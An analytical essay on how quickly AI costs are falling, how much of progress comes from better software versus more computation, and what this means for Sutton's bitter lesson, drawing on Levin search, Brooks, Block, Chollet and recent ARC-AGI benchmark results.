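*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

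How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

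These are the prices customers pay, which may differ from what the computation costs. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies can sell at a loss because investors cover the difference, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. Benchmark questions are also easier to check than most paid work.

Cheaper attempts help very little when people do the checking. If c falls 13-fold in the first example, from $0.10 to less than a cent, a success with the automatic check costs about $2.80 instead of $12. With the $20 human check, the cost falls from $2,010 to about $2,001.

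Falling prices can also make it worth waiting. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, computation that costs $1 million now will cost about $77,000 then. Starting now makes sense only if having the result a year earlier is worth the extra $923,000. It may be worth that to a company racing a competitor, but probably not to someone converting an archive of old documents.

Higher spending per task explains only part of the progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task models can complete kept doubling about every three months even under strict cost limits. It warns that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more economical than they are.

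### More computation or better methods?

Chips account for only a small part of a 13-fold fall in prices, since their performance per dollar improves by about 50% a year. Much of the rest comes from better software, including training methods and data. Researchers measure these gains by how much computation it takes to train a model of a given capability. If one model took 60 units of computation to train and an equally capable one takes 10 a year later, efficiency has risen sixfold.

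Comparing capability across years is difficult because old and new models rarely take the same tests. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on a single scale. Epoch AI explains that combining the capability scores with data on training computation then separates the effect of more computation from that of better software. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

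If training computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, the two together are worth a 30-fold increase in computation. Because the effects multiply, we can compare their contributions by taking logarithms:

share of better software = log 6 / log 30 ≈ 53%

Other estimates give different shares. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. If computation grows fivefold a year, better software would account for 41% of overall progress at the threefold rate, 63% at 16-fold and 72% at 60-fold. The two higher rates measure how quickly developers catch up with abilities that some model already has, which is probably easier than reaching new ones.

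Data from inside Anthropic suggest that software accounts for a large share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed a year earlier to continue OpenAI's old trend.

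It is not always clear which gains to count as software. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that software gains can also be mistaken for growth in computation. Engineers have to keep finding ways to make ever larger numbers of chips work together efficiently, but from outside, only the growth in computation is visible.

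Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because it is both a method and a way to use more computation. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and Kaplan uses them to show how much training after pretraining can add. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. Anthropic did not test all these models under the same conditions, so small differences in score mean little.

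### What does this mean for Sutton's lesson?

Sutton attributed the success of general methods to the falling price of computation, but by the estimates above, cheaper computation contributes surprisingly little. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, while training spending grows 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, then better software accounts for about 52% of the combined growth, larger budgets for 36% and cheaper computation for only 12%. These figures are very rough and come from different periods, but even after large corrections, cheaper computation would still have the smallest share.

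A defender of Sutton could reply that the better methods are themselves ways of using computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network process each token, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Researchers with little computation would have no reason to adopt it. Dividing the credit for progress between method and computation is misleading in such a case, because each is worth much less without the other.

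Finding better methods takes computation too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computation doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive with AI would also give them more computation to test their ideas. Counting that computation separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

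The reply is good, but it could make Sutton's claim impossible to refute, since every method that runs on a computer uses computation. A fair test would be whether a method's advantage grows with scale and whether it works without built-in knowledge of the subject. Reinforcement learning on checked answers does well on both, although somebody has to supply the problems and the checks. Better data could support either side, depending on who produces it. If models generate and filter the data, the gains come from computation, as Sutton would expect. But human knowledge still enters the system, through the training data instead of the program, if companies pay mathematicians and doctors to write it.

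## Does computation remove the difficulty or move it?

A doctor who writes training data for a language model still supplies medical skill, but earlier and in another form. In many of the cases so far, people have done something similar by designing the tests, choosing the problems or preparing the workplace. A theorem from 1973 shows how far computation could get with almost none of this help, and how much computing that would take.

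### A search through all possible programs

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin considered problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding a proof of limited length. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a modest amount of extra time.

The method behind the theorem, known as Levin search or universal search, needs no knowledge of the problem except how to check an answer. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its share. The search checks every answer that a program produces and stops at the first right one. If some l-bit program could find and check an answer in t steps on its own, the whole search takes at most about

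2ˡ × t

steps. The factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the problem. One program can solve sudokus of every size, for example, so a bigger grid raises t but not l. Theorists can therefore ignore the factor, but users can't. At l = 100, about as much information as 12 characters in a text file, it is about 10³⁰. If the program needs a million steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could take 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

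In principle, a difficult task can nearly always be turned into a search, as long as a computer can check the answer. The practical value comes from whatever shortens that search. A language model shortens it by making some programs far more likely than others. If it writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts, a user needs about 2¹⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the model has in effect supplied the other 90 bits. Some of that reduction comes from earlier computation, and some comes from the people who wrote the text the model learned from and designed its training method.

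### Are difficulty and complexity one scale?

Taking the logarithm of Levin's bound gives a measure of difficulty:

log₂(2ˡ × t) = l + log₂ t

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, similarly defines difficulty by counting the steps needed to find and verify an acceptable policy. Under this definition, Floridi's two scales are not independent, because the number of steps a solution takes is part of the difficulty of finding it. Doubling a solution's running time adds one unit of difficulty, as does making its program one bit longer.

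Hernández-Orallo holds that difficulty makes no sense until somebody sets a threshold for what counts as acceptable. This explains why Floridi calls chess both easy and complex. A short program can play legal moves, but beating a world champion takes a much longer program or a great deal of search. Floridi had the low threshold in mind when he called chess easy and a higher one when he called it complex.

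Verification can add a lot of time when results vary from trial to trial. To be 95% sure that a policy works at least 99% of the time, a tester needs to see 299 successes in a row. A program that runs in a thousandth of a second finishes those trials in less than a second, while a robot that takes a minute per trial needs about five hours.

There is still a good case for keeping the scales separate. A 10-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps and a 40-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps both total 50 units. But once someone has found and published both programs, the first still takes about a trillion steps per run, while the second takes about a thousand. The first task is like washing dishes, and the second is like tying shoes. A single total hides this difference between l and t, which is roughly Floridi's distinction.

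Faster hardware also affects the two parts differently. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can run a known program that takes 1,000 times as many steps, but in a blind search it can handle only ten more unknown bits. Computing steps are also a poor measure of difficulty when the search needs something other than computation. For example, no amount of computation will reveal how a brain tumour grows without patient records. Floridi's notion of skill is vaguer, but it can include such cases.

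### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Sutton wants machines to do as much of the searching as possible. About a week after his essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were doing far more of the work than Sutton had accounted for.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears, so the network applies the same small detector at every position. A detector three pixels wide and three high needs nine adjustable numbers. Learning a separate detector for each position in an image of 224 by 224 pixels would require about 450,000 adjustable numbers, and training examples with the pattern in every position.

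Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he writes, because they know stop signs are red and recognise red in different kinds of light. Engineers could teach a network this by choosing and labelling enough pictures, which Brooks argues builds in knowledge just as surely as programming it directly would. He makes the same point about the people who design each network and its training, and about the chip designers who work out which shortcuts will save power. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave their work out, and wants researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including this work and electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation in 2019, while a human brain uses 20.

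He cited reports that the computation on a single chip might soon double only every twenty years, and predicted that Sutton's advice would become impractical. That prediction has not held up, because chips have improved much faster and companies have spent far more on them. His accounting of the human work involved has held up better. OpenAI's researchers moved agents and ideas between groups during the Navier–Stokes work, and Anthropic's automated researchers did much better when people gave each one a different starting point.

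Sutton can accept most of these facts, since his essay lists convolution and certain invariances among the few ideas that survived in computer vision. He objects only to building in discoveries about the world, which he considers endlessly complex. The set of ideas that must be built in also changes. In 2020, Google researchers showed that vision transformers, which lack most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks, could match or beat the best of those networks after training on up to 300 million images. Sutton would have expected this success, though it took more data and computation, as Brooks had said it would.

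The disagreement is easier to judge by asking how often people have to supply the ingenuity. The 8,000 patterns in Deep Blue's evaluation function were useful only for chess. AlphaZero's designers wrote one method for three games, and transformers now process text, images and Go positions. If a team spends 100 years of combined work on a method that serves 10,000 tasks, the work averages about half a week per task. Brooks is right that the human work moves, but work that moves into a general method doesn't have to be repeated for the next problem. Labelled data supports his point better, because a company that has paid doctors for it must start again when it wants a model for tax law.

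### Does the result count as the ability?

Even if a machine needs little human help, it may reach a result so differently from a person that its success isn't evidence of whether it is intelligent. Floridi accepts this view. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act on its surroundings, adjust to what happens and achieve a goal without understanding anything. A task that is difficult for a person therefore need not be difficult for the machine. But because success can't show whether a machine is intelligent, Floridi needs another reason to deny that a successful one is.

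In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. If, for example, a judge types 20 remarks, each chosen from 1,000 sensible possibilities, the programmers need about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries to cover every possible sequence with a good reply. The machine would then talk as sensibly as its programmers, but it would not seem to be thinking, because it only finds the right line and prints it. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His machine is also an extreme case of Brooks's complaint, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the people who wrote the table.

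The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), replied that the size of the table matters. A table with 10⁶⁰ entries would have billions of times more entries than the Earth has atoms, and each further remark by the judge makes it 1,000 times larger. Any machine that people could build must produce its replies by a far more compact procedure. Someone who denies that such a machine understands anything therefore needs an argument about that procedure, not just a comparison with an impossible table. Size also matters in Levin search, which gives short programs the most time and so would reach a compact procedure vastly sooner than the table.

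Aaronson's argument doesn't prove that an efficient program understands, and it applies only when there are too many possibilities to store. For a small, fixed set of questions, a memorised list of answers takes little storage. Hernández-Orallo similarly thinks difficulty has no clear meaning for a handful of examples, because a lookup table could handle them all. A fair test needs a large supply of problems that are new to the system.

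The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around that requirement in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill alone proves little, he argued, because developers can reach almost any level of it by supplying enough knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its averages and weights, his formula is

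difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

AlphaZero plays superb chess but needed 44 million games to learn, so it scores poorly on Chollet's measure of intelligence. The formula does not include computation, which Chollet mentioned only as a possible addition. By this standard, generating huge amounts of practice is not a sign of intelligence, though thinking for a very long time about three examples might be.

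### Buying points on the ARC puzzles

Chollet published the definition along with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by making objects fall or deleting all but the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest based on the puzzles, two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

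In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. He kept those that reproduced the example grids and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. This solved about half of the public test puzzles, far more than GPT-4o solved directly. The examples were a weak verifier, because several rules can fit three pairs of grids. Each doubling of the number of programs added roughly three percentage points. At that rate, getting from 50% to 85% would have taken about 26 million programs per puzzle.

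OpenAI's o3 passed that level in December 2024. An early version scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, an average gain of 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation. At the same rate, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles.

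Spending more on computation raised scores less on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 in which at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported 24% for a contest entry that cost 20 cents per puzzle, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20, and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro at $30. A year later, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on the set and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% for the best contest entry, up from 24.03% the year before. Contest entries can spend at most $50 on computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Within two years, better training and methods had removed most of the need for the brute-force computation that o3 had used.

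Two small systems show how human knowledge can shorten the search. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), uses hand-designed pattern detectors to help it search for a short rule that explains the examples, without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

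Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its designers shaped around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids. Training it and producing the answers took about four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. On Brooks's accounting, it needed so little computation because skilled people had fitted it to the problem. Sutton's argument explains why general models, which nobody designed around coloured grids, did much better on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

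### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026, Chollet's team replaced static puzzles with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the goal and work out how everything behaves. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%.

The scoring penalises trial and error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

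(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes ten gets 1%. Only actions that change the game count. A model may reason for as long as it likes between moves, so the score punishes brute force in the game but not in the computer.

The Decoder also reports an experiment with Duke University on a harness, the software around a model that passes it information and stores its notes. Using a harness that people had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game those people knew and 0% on one they didn't. In this case human ingenuity did move into the surrounding software, but it didn't help with the unfamiliar game.

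Other software around a model is more general. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 38.3% from a second run, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it grew too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this test. ARC Prize now publishes results for both a standard setup, in which models keep only their own written notes, and a setup that uses the provider's memory features.

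| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

More reasoning sometimes cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% for $23,457 with reasoning set to "none" and 99.9% for $18,817 at "high". In the standard setup, the highest reasoning setting cost about half as much as the lowest and scored far better. A likely reason is that a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves, and every move takes computation.

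Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. The median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten first-time players, the standard The Decoder described at launch, but the result is still remarkable. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planned from them, using computation in place of experience of the game, which Chollet's formula rewards.

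People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, so the set Astra played contained at most 110, and its best run cost at least $170 per game. People would therefore still score higher if Chollet's formula included computation, though perhaps not for long if AI prices keep falling at the same rate.

Some of the difficulty may also have moved into training. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that models' reasoning still depended on how well their training covered a subject, which creates new ways for a test to leak into what they learn. Claude Opus 5, the first model to reach 30% on ARC-AGI-3, came out after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less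 over its predecessor. When a Witness game combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The pattern suggests that Opus 5 had practiced on similar games, although Anthropic has not explained its gain on ARC-AGI-3. Such practice cannot have supplied the particular rules of a hidden game, but it could have shortened the search, in Levin's terms, by teaching Opus 5 what sort of rules to try first.

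Most of the difficulty has gone for anyone who now wants a model to learn an unfamiliar game of this kind, because nobody has to write anything for that game. ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, since the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The designers will again have to invent problems that no model has practised and decide what counts as solving them, which is harder when the right answer is an idea that nobody has had yet.
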